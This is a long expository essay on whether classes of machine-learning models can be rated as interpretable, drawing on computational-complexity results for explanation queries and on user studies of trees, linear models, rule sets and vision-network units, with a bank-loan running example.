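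Suppose that a bank gives 3 points for a steady job, 2 for low debt, 2 for no late payments, 1 for a long credit history and 1 for owning a home. It approves anyone with at least 5 points. This is a perceptron, a linear model that compares its sum with a threshold. One applicant has a steady job and a long credit history but none of the rest. She has 4 points, so the bank refuses her. Barceló and colleagues define three queries that apply to a case like this:

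- **Minimum change required** asks how few inputs would have to change to flip the prediction. Here the answer is one, since owning a home would bring her to 5 points.
- **Minimum sufficient reason** asks for the smallest set of her inputs that fixes the prediction whatever the other inputs are. Here it has three members: high debt, late payments and no home. With those fixed, nobody can get more than 4 points. No two inputs are enough.
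- **Counting completions** asks how many combinations of the remaining inputs lead to approval when some inputs are already fixed. If an applicant has high debt and late payments, the other three inputs can combine in eight ways, and only one of them reaches 5 points. The chance of approval is therefore one in eight, if all eight combinations are equally likely.

These are sensible questions. A refused applicant wants to know what she could change, and a bank that has to give reasons could use a short sufficient reason. With five inputs, anyone can find the answers with a pencil. Complexity theory is about how quickly the work grows as models get larger, and it sorts problems into classes of its own:

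- A problem is in **PTIME** if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. If the power is 2, a model twice as large takes four times as long.
- For an **NP-complete** problem, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one. Most researchers believe that there isn't one, and the work can double with every extra input.
- For a **coNP-complete** problem, one counterexample quickly disproves a claim, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm that there are no counterexamples.
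- **Σ₂ᵖ-complete** problems are harder, because even checking a proposed answer can take exponentially long.
- A **#P-complete** problem requires counting all the solutions instead of finding one. Researchers believe that this is harder still.

Barceló and colleagues replace decision trees with free binary decision diagrams, a slightly broader class in which branches can rejoin and no path contains the same question twice. Their neural networks are multilayer perceptrons. They also add a fourth query, checking whether a given set of inputs is a sufficient reason.

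| Query | Binary decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Multilayer networks are the hardest class, or tie for hardest, on every query in the table, which gives a mathematical counterpart to the common belief that they are less interpretable. The order of perceptrons and decision diagrams depends on the query. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for perceptrons, while counting is easier for decision diagrams.

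A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of inputs that guarantees it, whatever the other inputs are. To find the smallest one for a perceptron's decision about an applicant, a computer can rank the applicant's inputs by how strongly each supports the decision, then take them from the top until the rest can't reverse it. A decision tree has no such ranking, because the importance of a question depends on the earlier answers. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees.

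Counting the input combinations that lead to approval is easy in a tree because each path leaves some inputs untested. With five yes-or-no inputs, a path that tests two of them covers 2³ = 8 of the 32 combinations, and the computer adds up the combinations covered by the paths that end in approval. For a perceptron, the computer has to count the combinations whose total weight reaches a threshold. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is about choosing items to fit in a bag of limited capacity.

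Although perceptrons and multilayer networks tie on counting, the problem is still easier to handle for perceptrons. If the weights are small whole numbers, as in the points system above, a computer can count with a manageable amount of work by tallying how many combinations give each total. For other weights, it can approximate the count efficiently. Under standard assumptions, neither method works for multilayer networks in general.

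Barceló and colleagues also found that, under a further assumption and with limits on the precision of the weights, finding the smallest change is strictly easier for networks with six layers than for networks with 36. They don't claim that theirs is the definitive notion of interpretability, and they point out that the ranking depends on the choice of queries.

### Different queries, different rankings

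Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) chose nine queries in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*. Three are about explaining a prediction, and six are about checking how a model behaves. For example, a bank might check that a higher income can never turn an approval into a refusal.

They found that a computer can answer all nine questions efficiently for decision trees. For the other six classes they studied, it can't answer any of the questions efficiently unless the mathematical conjecture P ≠ NP is false. Those classes are random forests, boosted trees, two kinds of neural network, rule lists and a simple kind of rule set. By this standard, rules belong with neural networks, although Guidotti and colleagues' survey lists them next to trees.

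The perfect result for trees is compatible with the finding by Barceló and colleagues that the smallest sufficient reason is hard to find even in a tree. Audemard and colleagues ask only for a sufficient reason from which nothing can be removed. For a tree, a computer can find one quickly by starting with all of an applicant's inputs and dropping them one at a time, as long as the rest still fix the prediction. The reason it finds might have six inputs when another has only three.

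Combining models also makes a large difference. An ensemble is a group of models that vote on each prediction, and a random forest is an ensemble of trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines how the difficulty depends on the number and type of models. Counting is already hard with one linear model, and two are enough to make it hard to check a sufficient reason or find the smallest change. The paper's proof that finding the smallest sufficient reason is as hard as in a multilayer network uses five linear models.

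Two linear models can be much harder to analyze than one because together they can require an exact total. Suppose that one model approves applicants with at least 100 points and another, with the same weights, approves those with at most 100. Both approve only if the total is exactly 100. To find out whether both could approve any applicant, a computer has to look for a set of weights that adds up to that total. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. With only the first model, the computer would just need to add up all the positive weights and check whether the sum is at least 100.

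For trees, by contrast, most of the queries are in PTIME if the number of trees is fixed, although finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for one tree. The work grows roughly as mᵏ for k trees with m endpoints each. Three trees with 100 endpoints each need about a million steps, whereas 100 trees with four endpoints each could need 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones if explanations matter. This advice suits someone writing software to produce explanations, but it might not suit a loan officer who has to read the trees, since three trees with 100 endpoints each would fill several pages.

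Explanations can be much harder to compute for some GAMs than for others. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) compares GAMs whose curves are splines, made of simple polynomial pieces, with GAMs whose curves come from small neural networks or sets of boosted trees. If the inputs can be any real number, a computer can quickly find the smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason for the spline version, but both problems are hard for the other two. Someone looking at the plotted curves might not notice any difference between the three.

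The difficulty also depends on how many values each input can take. If each input has only a few possible values, like the five levels of the staircase in Chen and colleagues' loan model, the smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason are easy to find for all three kinds of GAM, because a computer can list the values of every curve.

How hard an explanation is to compute even depends on whether the bank wants to explain the score or the decision. If each input has only a few possible values, a computer can calculate SHAP values for a GAM's score in polynomial time. If the inputs are independent, each input's share is its own term minus that term's average. Calculating SHAP values becomes #P-complete once the bank turns the same score into "approve" or "refuse".

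### From the class to one model

If a query is proven easy for a class of models, it is easy for every model in that class. For example, if a computer can find the smallest change for any decision tree in polynomial time, it can do so for the tree a bank runs, within a time limit that depends only on the tree's size. This guarantee is the strongest argument for rating models by class.

Hardness results for a class don't carry over to its individual models in the same way. They mean that no known method answers the query quickly for every model in the class as the models grow, so the query may still be easy for any number of individual models.

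The two-rule model for the FICO data, for example, has six conditions, so there are at most 2⁶ = 64 combinations of conditions, and a computer could answer questions about the model by checking them all. Yet Audemard and colleagues found all nine queries hard for simple rule sets as a class. Similarly, a computer that evaluates a million combinations per second can try every input to a neural network with 23 yes-or-no inputs in about eight seconds, which is enough to find the smallest change for any applicant.

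Complexity theory describes how work grows over an infinite series of models, so it can't rate a single model, whose size is fixed. It also measures a computer's work, not a person's. A computer can almost instantly find the smallest change to an applicant's inputs that would alter the decision of the bank's 150-input model, but the applicant can't act on an answer like "lower V12".

Classes also overlap, so one model can have several ratings. Barceló and colleagues define a perceptron as a multilayer perceptron with no hidden layers. The five-input points system is therefore both a linear model and a neural network, and the table rates those two classes differently. A hard class can contain easy members, so the theorems don't contradict one another. But someone who rates models by class has to choose which class's rating to use.

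People can always define a narrower class that contains a given model, so deciding to rate the model by its narrowest class doesn't settle which class to use. For example, they could narrow "linear models" to "linear models with ten inputs" and then to "linear models with ten inputs that have plain-language names". The rating gets more informative at each step, but only because the class definition includes more details about the individual model.

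A similar problem arises with rule lists, which Rudin and colleagues describe as one-sided decision trees. That is true if each question in the tree can be a whole rule, such as "does the applicant have low debt and no late payments?". Audemard and colleagues allow only questions about one input at a time, and rewriting a rule list as a tree of that kind can make it far larger. If a computer could always do this rewriting quickly, rule lists would be as easy to query as trees. The same loan policy can therefore belong to the easiest class to query or one of the hardest, depending on whether it is written as a tree or a rule list.

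In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton rejects rating whole classes of models by interpretability. He argues that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees aren't intrinsically interpretable, and that any of them, if large enough, could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

The researcher's formula in the previous section, x₁ + x₂ − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), is a network of this kind. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, the network needs only two hidden units, and most people could work out its output in a few seconds. By Lipton's test of simulatability, it is much more interpretable than the 150-input linear model.

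Two linear models can also differ in how often their inputs contain errors. Rudin points out that people make typing errors when they enter data by hand. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 78% of applications to the 150-input model will contain at least one error, compared with about 10% for a model with ten inputs.

Lipton argues that even the claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks depends on what "interpretable" means. He considers the claim uncontroversial if the word means algorithmic transparency. But to match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily processed inputs, and then it loses decomposability. A network can usually work with raw inputs that people still understand.

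How interpretable a model is also depends on the data. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) compares a linear model with boosted trees on a mortality dataset, in a test where only age and body mass index should affect the output. It reports that when the true relationship was even moderately nonlinear, the linear model started to use irrelevant inputs. The paper favors the boosted trees in such cases, even when both models are equally accurate. Here "interpretable" means that a model gives people a true picture of the data, which a linear model can fail to do even when it is very easy to read. This sense differs from simulatability, since nobody could work through a large set of boosted trees by hand.

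### What the label is good for

Defenders of class ratings can reasonably reply that people can rate a model by its class without inspecting it or running an experiment, and even before it exists. A bank deciding which software to buy can't measure the interpretability of a model that nobody has trained yet, but it can ask for a decision tree instead of a neural network.

The label may also be right on average. The user experiment in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) broadly supports the usual ranking of trees and logistic regression above neural networks, and Barceló and colleagues' results are consistent with it. A bank that knows only the classes of two models should probably expect a tree to be more interpretable than a neural network.

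How well a model's class predicts its interpretability depends on how much the members of the class vary. *On The Stability of Interpretable Models* (2018) found considerable variation in the structure of models from the supposedly interpretable classes. Linear models were more stable than the others but less accurate, while trees varied more. The average interpretability of a class also depends on which models people build. Trees might deserve their reputation because people usually draw small ones, in which case that reputation is weak evidence that a tree with 1,023 questions is interpretable.

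Calling a whole class of models interpretable is hardest to justify after training, because the bank can then inspect the model itself. Even before training, the bank can easily add requirements beyond the class, such as a limit on size. For example, it can ask for "a decision tree with at most 15 questions about inputs that our customers understand", which rules out the tree with 1,023 questions.

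## How much do models of one class differ for the people who use them?

The most direct way to find out whether one decision tree is easier to use than another is to give both to people and compare how they do. Researchers have run several such experiments, mostly between 2016 and 2023. Participants worked out what a model would predict, used a model to estimate prices, or had a chance to catch its mistakes. People often performed quite differently with different models of the same class, but which model worked better depended on the task.

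### Running models by hand

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) compares different classes of model. Each of 1,000 people recruited online ran a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The tree was shown as a flow chart, and the other two as worksheets that spelled out every multiplication and addition. Participants first worked out each model's yes-or-no answer for one set of inputs. They then had to give the new answer after one input was changed, this time without blanks for redoing the sums.

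The inputs were numbers with no meaning, so knowledge of a subject couldn't help. Guessing would give 50% correct answers on each question and 25% on both together. These are the results for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said that they had really tried:

| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 77% | 64% | 60% |
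| Changed inputs | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

The order matches the usual ranking. But on the original inputs, participants did 13 percentage points better with trees than with logistic regression, although researchers usually call both classes interpretable. They did only four points better with logistic regression than with neural networks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did clearly worse with networks than with logistic regression only on the changed inputs, where they did no better with networks than by guessing.

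Even the better scores are modest if you allow for guessing. If everyone either knew the answer or tossed a coin, a score of 77% means about 54% knew the tree's answer, and a score of 64% means about 27% knew the logistic regression's. Those regressions had two to five inputs, compared with 150 in the bank's model. The researchers suspect that some participants never understood the worksheets.

The experiment also covers differences within a class, because the researchers counted the operations a model needs for a given input. In a tree, each question takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended and making the comparison. Reaching the endpoint takes two more. In one of their trees, an input that passes through five questions needs 17 operations, and one that passes through ten needs 32.

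Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, and with trees they also made more mistakes. Accuracy showed no clear trend with logistic regressions and neural networks, but those models covered a much narrower range of operation counts than the trees did, so this is weak evidence that the number of operations doesn't affect accuracy in those classes.

Every neural network also needed more operations than every logistic regression, so some of the difference between these two classes may be due to the number of operations. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, but the study included no regression or tree that long. Even these networks were tiny. The paper describes a single hidden layer of three units, although its screenshot shows two such layers. Some people still needed more than half an hour to work through one network.

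### What makes a tree harder to use

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, studied only trees. They surveyed 69 people (students, data-mining experts and other IT specialists), 52 of whom answered all 98 questions. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds, and had between 3 and 11 endpoints.

Respondents used the trees to classify an animal, work out what would have to change for it to be put in a different class, check whether a statement agreed with the tree, and look for an unusual property, such as being a bird that can't fly. They got 98% of the classifications right but only 73% of the searches for unusual properties, which require reading much more of the tree.

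How far down a decision tree people had to read to answer a question mattered most. When Piltaver and colleagues increased this depth but kept the tree's shape the same, respondents took significantly longer to classify an animal in 13 of 18 comparisons and found the question significantly harder in 16. Extra endpoints also slowed people down, but not when the answer was close to the top.

A clerk can find the same decision tree easy to use for one applicant and hard to use for another. If the first question in a bank's tree is whether the applicant has a payment more than 90 days late, and a yes means refusal, the clerk can explain that refusal at once, even if the tree contains hundreds of other questions. For an applicant who passes the first question, the clerk has to follow more of the tree to explain the decision.

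When respondents rated whole trees, the number of endpoints predicted their ratings well. They also compared pairs of trees on a scale from 0 (equally comprehensible) to 3 (one is much more comprehensible):

| Comparison | Average preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Coloured diagram or plain text, same tree | 2.3 |
| 4 or 10 endpoints | 1.9 |
| Meaningful or meaningless names | 1.5 |
| Tidy or random layout, same tree | 0.6 |

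So in respondents' opinion, a better drawing of the same tree helped at least as much as cutting it from ten endpoints to four. But each figure comes from only one pair of trees, and respondents may have preferred the coloured diagrams partly because they had already spent most of the survey with them. The depth of the whole tree made almost no difference when the number of endpoints and the number of branches per question stayed the same.

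Such findings may be useful during training. A 2023 workshop paper, *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, reports that modelling users' comprehension significantly improved how well people understood trees and classified cases with them, including on data about Crohn's disease. If one tree-building method produces trees that people understand better than another's, a bank can't tell how understandable its model will be just from knowing that it is a decision tree.

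### What makes rules slower to read

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested decision sets, also called rule sets, on 900 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The rules described either which foods imaginary aliens preferred or which medicines were right for them, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about real patients.

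Participants had to choose a recommendation that fitted the rules, check one the researchers suggested, or say whether changing one input would affect whether it was correct. The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and the number of times the relevant inputs appeared. A loan model, for example, might define the new concept "overstretched" as having high debt and using more than half of the credit limit.

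The table gives the average change in response time for correct answers:

| Change to the rules | Medical version | Food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more option in each line's output | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the inputs | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |

At these rates, going from two lines to ten adds 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five adds about 24. The effect of repetition could be chance. The effect of length is statistically firm in only one version of the experiment, after a correction for the large number of tests. (The text of the paper names the food version, but the p-values in its table point to the medical one.)

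Lage and colleagues had expected that giving a concept its own name and definition would help. Instead, people were 13 seconds faster in the medical version, and 8 seconds faster in the food version, when the rule spelled the concept out. They may have preferred reading one long line to jumping between two short ones. This is a practical problem for making a model interpretable by reducing it to a few named concepts. But the participants had little time to get used to the definitions, and a loan officer who uses "overstretched" every day would probably stop looking it up.

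None of these kinds of complexity clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. They took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed input than to choose a recommendation, and they got more of those questions wrong.

The results also apply to a select group. After exclusions, 367 of the 900 participants remained, and nearly all the others had failed the practice questions. Rules of this kind were apparently too hard for more than half of the people recruited to use without more training, even though the rule sets in the test of length had at most ten lines, which is tiny for machine learning.

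### Two linear models with the same predictions

Trees and rules of different sizes usually make different predictions, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided this problem in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. (The final version came out in 2021.)

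Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a linear model. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used those and six more inputs. Some people saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose the apartments so that, with one exception, both models predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000. Everyone also saw all eight facts about each apartment, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

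#### Predicting the model's output

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its prediction. Those who saw the two-input formula did best. Their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than that of the other groups that had a model, judging by the published test statistics and group sizes. This is a large effect, since a standard deviation here measures how much participants typically differ from one another.

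The people who saw the eight-input formula were the worst at predicting the model's output, behind even those who saw no formula. The statistics imply that they did about 1.1 standard deviations worse than the people who saw the other open model, though both models are linear and almost equally accurate. The researchers hadn't planned to test whether the eight-input group would do worst, but they found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth.

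#### Following good advice

For ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by adopting the model's prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow a two-input model whose workings they could see more closely than an eight-input model whose workings were hidden. They found no significant difference in either experiment, and the gap was about 0.06 standard deviations in both. They sized the first experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so a large effect is unlikely.

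People in the first experiment said they were more confident in the open two-input model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't act on that added confidence. This is a good reason not to treat trust ratings as evidence that people will rely on a model when they should.

In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated each price before and after seeing the model's prediction, so that the researchers could measure how far they moved towards it. Someone who first estimated $800,000, saw a prediction of $1.2 million and settled on $1 million had moved halfway. Again, the researchers found no meaningful difference between the open two-input model and the hidden eight-input model.

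#### Noticing mistakes

The models added $350,000 to an apartment's predicted price for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms. To exploit this, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms raised its predicted price by $700,000.

People who saw the formula could have spotted the problem, but they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who didn't see the formula. The effect was fairly small, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. The results were less consistent for an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw a formula estimated its price less accurately, but they didn't stay significantly closer to the model's prediction.

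Too much information seems to be the reason. When people in the third experiment had to estimate the price before they saw the model, those with an open model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared for people who saw a message pointing out apartments with an unusual layout.

These results complicate, but don't refute, the argument that a doctor who could read the pneumonia model might have noticed what it had learned about asthma. A doctor who sets out to inspect a model can spend an afternoon on it, whereas the participants were lay people who judged apartments one after another. But a loan officer's usual work is probably closer to what the participants did. A bank that wants its staff to catch mistakes may get more from warning them about unusual applicants than from showing them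 all the model's weights.

### Image networks

Nobody can run a large neural network by hand, so experiments on them need a different task. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested how well people understand individual units, the parts of an image network that are supposed to respond to particular features.

Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then chose which of two new images activates it more, so guessing would be right half the time. The example images were either real photographs or pictures generated by feature visualisation. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks, and about 76,000 of those answers passed the quality checks.

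Neither larger nor newer networks did better. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images rather than about one million. When the examples were photographs, people got roughly 80% right for every network, and most differences between networks could be due to chance. The newest designs in the study, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored lower than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old at the time.

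With generated pictures, a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs did significantly better than its ordinary version, and better than every other network except GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues' conclusion that no choice of size, data, design or training method seems to help is therefore a little too strong for these pictures. Even for that network, though, photographs were more helpful than generated pictures.

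Even within one network, people understood some units far better than others, and these differences were much larger than those between networks. Part of this variation is noise, because each unit's score comes from about 30 people. If a unit's true score were 80%, chance would typically move the measured score by about 7 points. None of the properties the researchers tested, such as how rarely a unit responds, predicted which units people understand.

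The score of 80% also came from an easy test, because the two new images were the most extreme examples in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme images. Scores fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with generated pictures. Units that people understood well in the easy test weren't reliably easy to understand in the harder one.

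This is a narrow kind of interpretability, since someone can understand a single unit and still understand little of the network. The study also left out the largest vision model of the time, which had 22 billion parameters, because its developers hadn't released it. Zimmermann and colleagues doubt that including it would have changed the result.

### Differences between users

An average can hide large differences between people. In Piltaver and colleagues' survey, students were about three times as likely as experts to classify an animal wrongly, although both groups rarely made mistakes. The gap was wider on harder tasks. Experts got 96% of answers right and students got 83% right when they had to work out how to change an animal's class. When they looked for unusual properties, experts got 89% right and students 64%. The two groups did equally well at checking statements. Piltaver and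 colleagues warn that surveys of students alone could be biased.

People also differ in which tree they prefer. Respondents compared a tree whose questions had two possible answers with a shallower version whose questions had three. Most had a clear preference, split about evenly between the two trees. On average, neither tree seemed better, but that result would mislead almost anyone with a preference. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) raises a similar question about GAMs. Two GAMs can predict about equally well but have very different curves, so the best choice may depend on who reads them.

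Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, included differences between people in their analysis. Their 796 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and had to choose the model that would be more accurate in practice. One was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, where the Los Angeles model did worse.

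Each explanation was a bar chart of the inputs that mattered most to a prediction. Some charts showed the contributions of inputs in a linear model, either ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the weights, or lasso regression, which penalizes their absolute values. Others showed SHAP values for a more complex model. A last group of participants got a placebo chart with bars of random length.

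Dinu and colleagues assumed that nobody can measure interpretability directly. They estimated the chance of a correct answer with a formula that gives each person an ability and each question, or item, an easiness:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability + easiness + other factors)))

The other factors include the type of explanation, the number of bars and the person's education. If someone has a 50% chance of answering a question of average difficulty correctly, a question one standard deviation easier would raise that chance to about 64%, by the researchers' cautious estimate. The differences between questions were larger than those between people, and larger than almost any effect of the explanations.

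That result needs some care, because the charts also displayed each model's error on the example. Some participants may simply have picked the model with the smaller error, although the instructions told them not to. This would make a question easy or hard for reasons that have nothing to do with the explanation. It would also account for the placebo's surprisingly good results:

| Explanation | Correct with 19 inputs | Correct with eight more inputs |
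|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Someone who always picked the smaller error would answer five of the ten questions correctly with 19 inputs, and six of the ten with the extra inputs. The placebo group, which saw random bars, scored almost exactly the same. Compared with that group, all three real explanations helped slightly with 19 inputs. With the extra inputs, only SHAP helped, and people who saw the ridge or lasso charts did worse than the placebo group.

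The number of bars had no detectable effect on whether people chose the better model. Dinu and colleagues contrast this with the finding that people can predict a linear model's output more easily when it has fewer inputs. They question whether simulatability is a good proxy for interpretability, since a change that helps people predict a model's output may not help them judge the model.

The doubt is reasonable, but this experiment is only an indirect test. Participants never tried to predict either model's output, so the researchers couldn't check whether people who predicted better also chose better. Removing bars from a chart also shortens the description of a model without changing the model itself, whereas removing inputs changes the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they measured several outcomes in the same people. People were not detectably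 better at following good advice from the model that was easiest to predict, and those who saw a formula were worse at correcting a serious mistake.

### Variation within a class and between classes

None of these experiments measures differences within a class and differences between classes on the same scale. For predicting a model's output, the gap between the two open linear models looks at least as large as the gaps between classes. But the two experiments used different tasks and people. An average error over ten apartments is also less noisy than one yes-or-no answer, which makes the gap between the linear models look larger in standard deviations.

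A better design would give people several classes of model in several sizes. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, an earlier paper by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues about the design of their survey, describes an experiment of roughly this kind that Huysmans and colleagues published in 2011. Inexperienced users answered questions with decision tables, trees and rules. They were faster and more accurate with tables than with trees or rules, and with smaller models than with larger ones. Piltaver and colleagues don't say whether class or size mattered more.

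Recent studies don't fill this gap or repeat any of the older experiments. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people had to infer what a decision tree would do in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The test used only one tree, so it can't show how much trees vary. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tests two extensions of GAMs on 25 people, from novices to experts. All of them answered the questions about the new type of model before they saw the other, which the researchers note as a caveat. Any difference between the two could be partly due to practice or tiredness.

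The older experiments also tested a narrow range of models. The trees in Piltaver and colleagues' survey had at most 11 endpoints, and the linear models whose output people had to work out or guess had at most eight inputs. Nobody used a tree with 1,023 questions or a regression with 150 inputs, so models within those classes probably vary more than the experiments show. The differences between classes may also be larger than the experiments show, because the neural networks that people ran by hand were far smaller than most networks in practical use.

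Most participants were also lay people or students. The experiments therefore can't show how well a loan officer would do after a year with the same model, or whether she would find a long but familiar list of inputs easier than a short, unfamiliar one.

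## Can two models of the same class and size still differ?

The experiments with users give some support for limiting a model's size, for example to 15 questions for a decision tree. But two trees with 15 questions can give customers very different explanations, and so can two linear models with the same ten inputs. The differences depend on which questions or weights a model contains, how the training algorithm chose them and what data was available to it.

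### How many inputs a rule mentions

Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, show two trees for the Sensorless dataset, which is about diagnosing electric drives. The trees have the same size and similar accuracy, and neither is more than four questions deep. CART built one of them, and the researchers' own algorithm built the other. In each tree, the endpoint that covers the most training examples covers about 11,500 of them, and both endpoints predict the same class. These are the rules for reaching them, where D9, D10 and D11 are inputs:

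- **CART:** D11 is between −0.11 and 0.07, D9 is above −0.01, and D10 is at most 0.03.
- **New algorithm:** D11 is between −0.01 and 0.03.

To understand why the model made this diagnosis, an engineer has to consider three measurements with one tree but only one with the other.

Souza and colleagues measure this difference by explanation size, which is the number of different inputs on the path to an endpoint. Several questions about one input count only once, because they merge into a range. Suppose a path checks whether an applicant uses less than 80% of the credit limit, then less than 50%, then more than 10%. The explanation for these three questions is just "between 10% and 50%".

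The explanation size of a whole tree is the average over all examples. If 60% of applicants reach endpoints that involve one input, 30% reach endpoints with two and 10% reach endpoints with three, the average explanation size is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5.

A tree might keep its explanations short by testing the same few inputs repeatedly, which would make it very deep. Souza and colleagues prove a limit on how deep it needs to be. If the shallowest tree that classifies all n examples correctly has depth d, there is a tree with the smallest possible maximum explanation size and a depth of at most 2d + log n. For 1,000 examples and a depth of 8, this worst-case bound is about 26 (taking the logarithm to base 2), which is rather loose. They also prove that a tree can't always have the best depth and the best explanation size at once.

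The proof starts from a tree that branches on every value of an input at once, so no input needs to come up twice on a path. It then replaces each branching with a series of yes-or-no questions, arranged so that the largest groups need the fewest questions. Finding the ideal starting tree would take too long in practice, so the researchers designed a faster algorithm, SER-DT.

SER-DT counts the pairs of examples in a group that have different outcomes. A tree that leaves such a pair together at an endpoint must get one of them wrong. The algorithm scores a group by multiplying its number of pairs by its size, then looks for a question that gives each side at most half that score. A group of six applicants who repaid and four who defaulted has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs and a score of 24 × 10 = 240. A question might send five who repaid and one who defaulted to the left, and the other four to the right.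 The left side then scores 5 × 1 × 6 = 30 and the right side 1 × 3 × 4 = 12. Both are below 120, so the question is allowed. If no question passes, the algorithm picks one input and splits the group into examples below a certain value, equal to it and above it.

Several questions usually pass, so the algorithm can favour short explanations when it chooses among them. It takes each question's Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the outcomes are after the split, and multiplies it by 0.97 if the path has already used that question's input. It then picks the question with the lowest result. A question about a reused input with an impurity of 0.305 therefore counts as 0.296 and is chosen over a question about a new input at 0.300.

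Souza and colleagues compared SER-DT with CART on 20 datasets, limiting both to a maximum depth of six. One dataset is about credit card defaults.

| | SER-DT, all datasets | CART, all datasets | SER-DT, credit cards | CART, credit cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% | 81.9% |
| Average explanation size | 2.93 | 3.97 | 1.45 | 4.29 |
| Largest explanation size | 4.69 | 5.19 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

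On the credit-card dataset, a typical explanation involves one or two inputs instead of four, and the model is no less accurate. On some other datasets, shorter explanations came with lower accuracy. CART was more accurate than SER-DT by over one percentage point on four datasets and less accurate by that margin on three. The averages also depend partly on the Sensorless dataset, where SER-DT was seven points more accurate at this depth. Without it, CART would be ahead by about 0.3 points on average.

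Nobody has shown that people find these trees easier to use. Souza and colleagues cite the survey by Piltaver and colleagues, but its main finding was about a different property, how far down a tree people had to read. Explanation size also doesn't reflect what the inputs mean. "D11 is between −0.01 and 0.03" is a very short explanation, but useful only to someone who knows what D11 is.

### Conditions that make no difference

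A path can also contain conditions that have no bearing on the decision. Suppose that a bank refuses anyone with at least one of n red flags, such as a past bankruptcy or a missed payment. If xᵢ is 1 when an applicant has flag i and 0 otherwise, the bank refuses whenever

x₁ or x₂ or … or xₙ

is 1. A decision tree for this policy asks about the flags in order and stops at the first yes.

An applicant who has only the last flag has the input 0, 0, …, 0, 1, and her path has n conditions: x₁ = 0, …, xₙ₋₁ = 0, xₙ = 1. But xₙ = 1 is a sufficient reason by itself, because the bank would have refused her whatever the other answers were. With ten flags, nine of the ten conditions on her path are redundant. If the bank listed the whole path in its letter, it would be giving her the absence of a bankruptcy, the absence of unpaid tax, and so on as reasons for the refusal, along with the missed payment.

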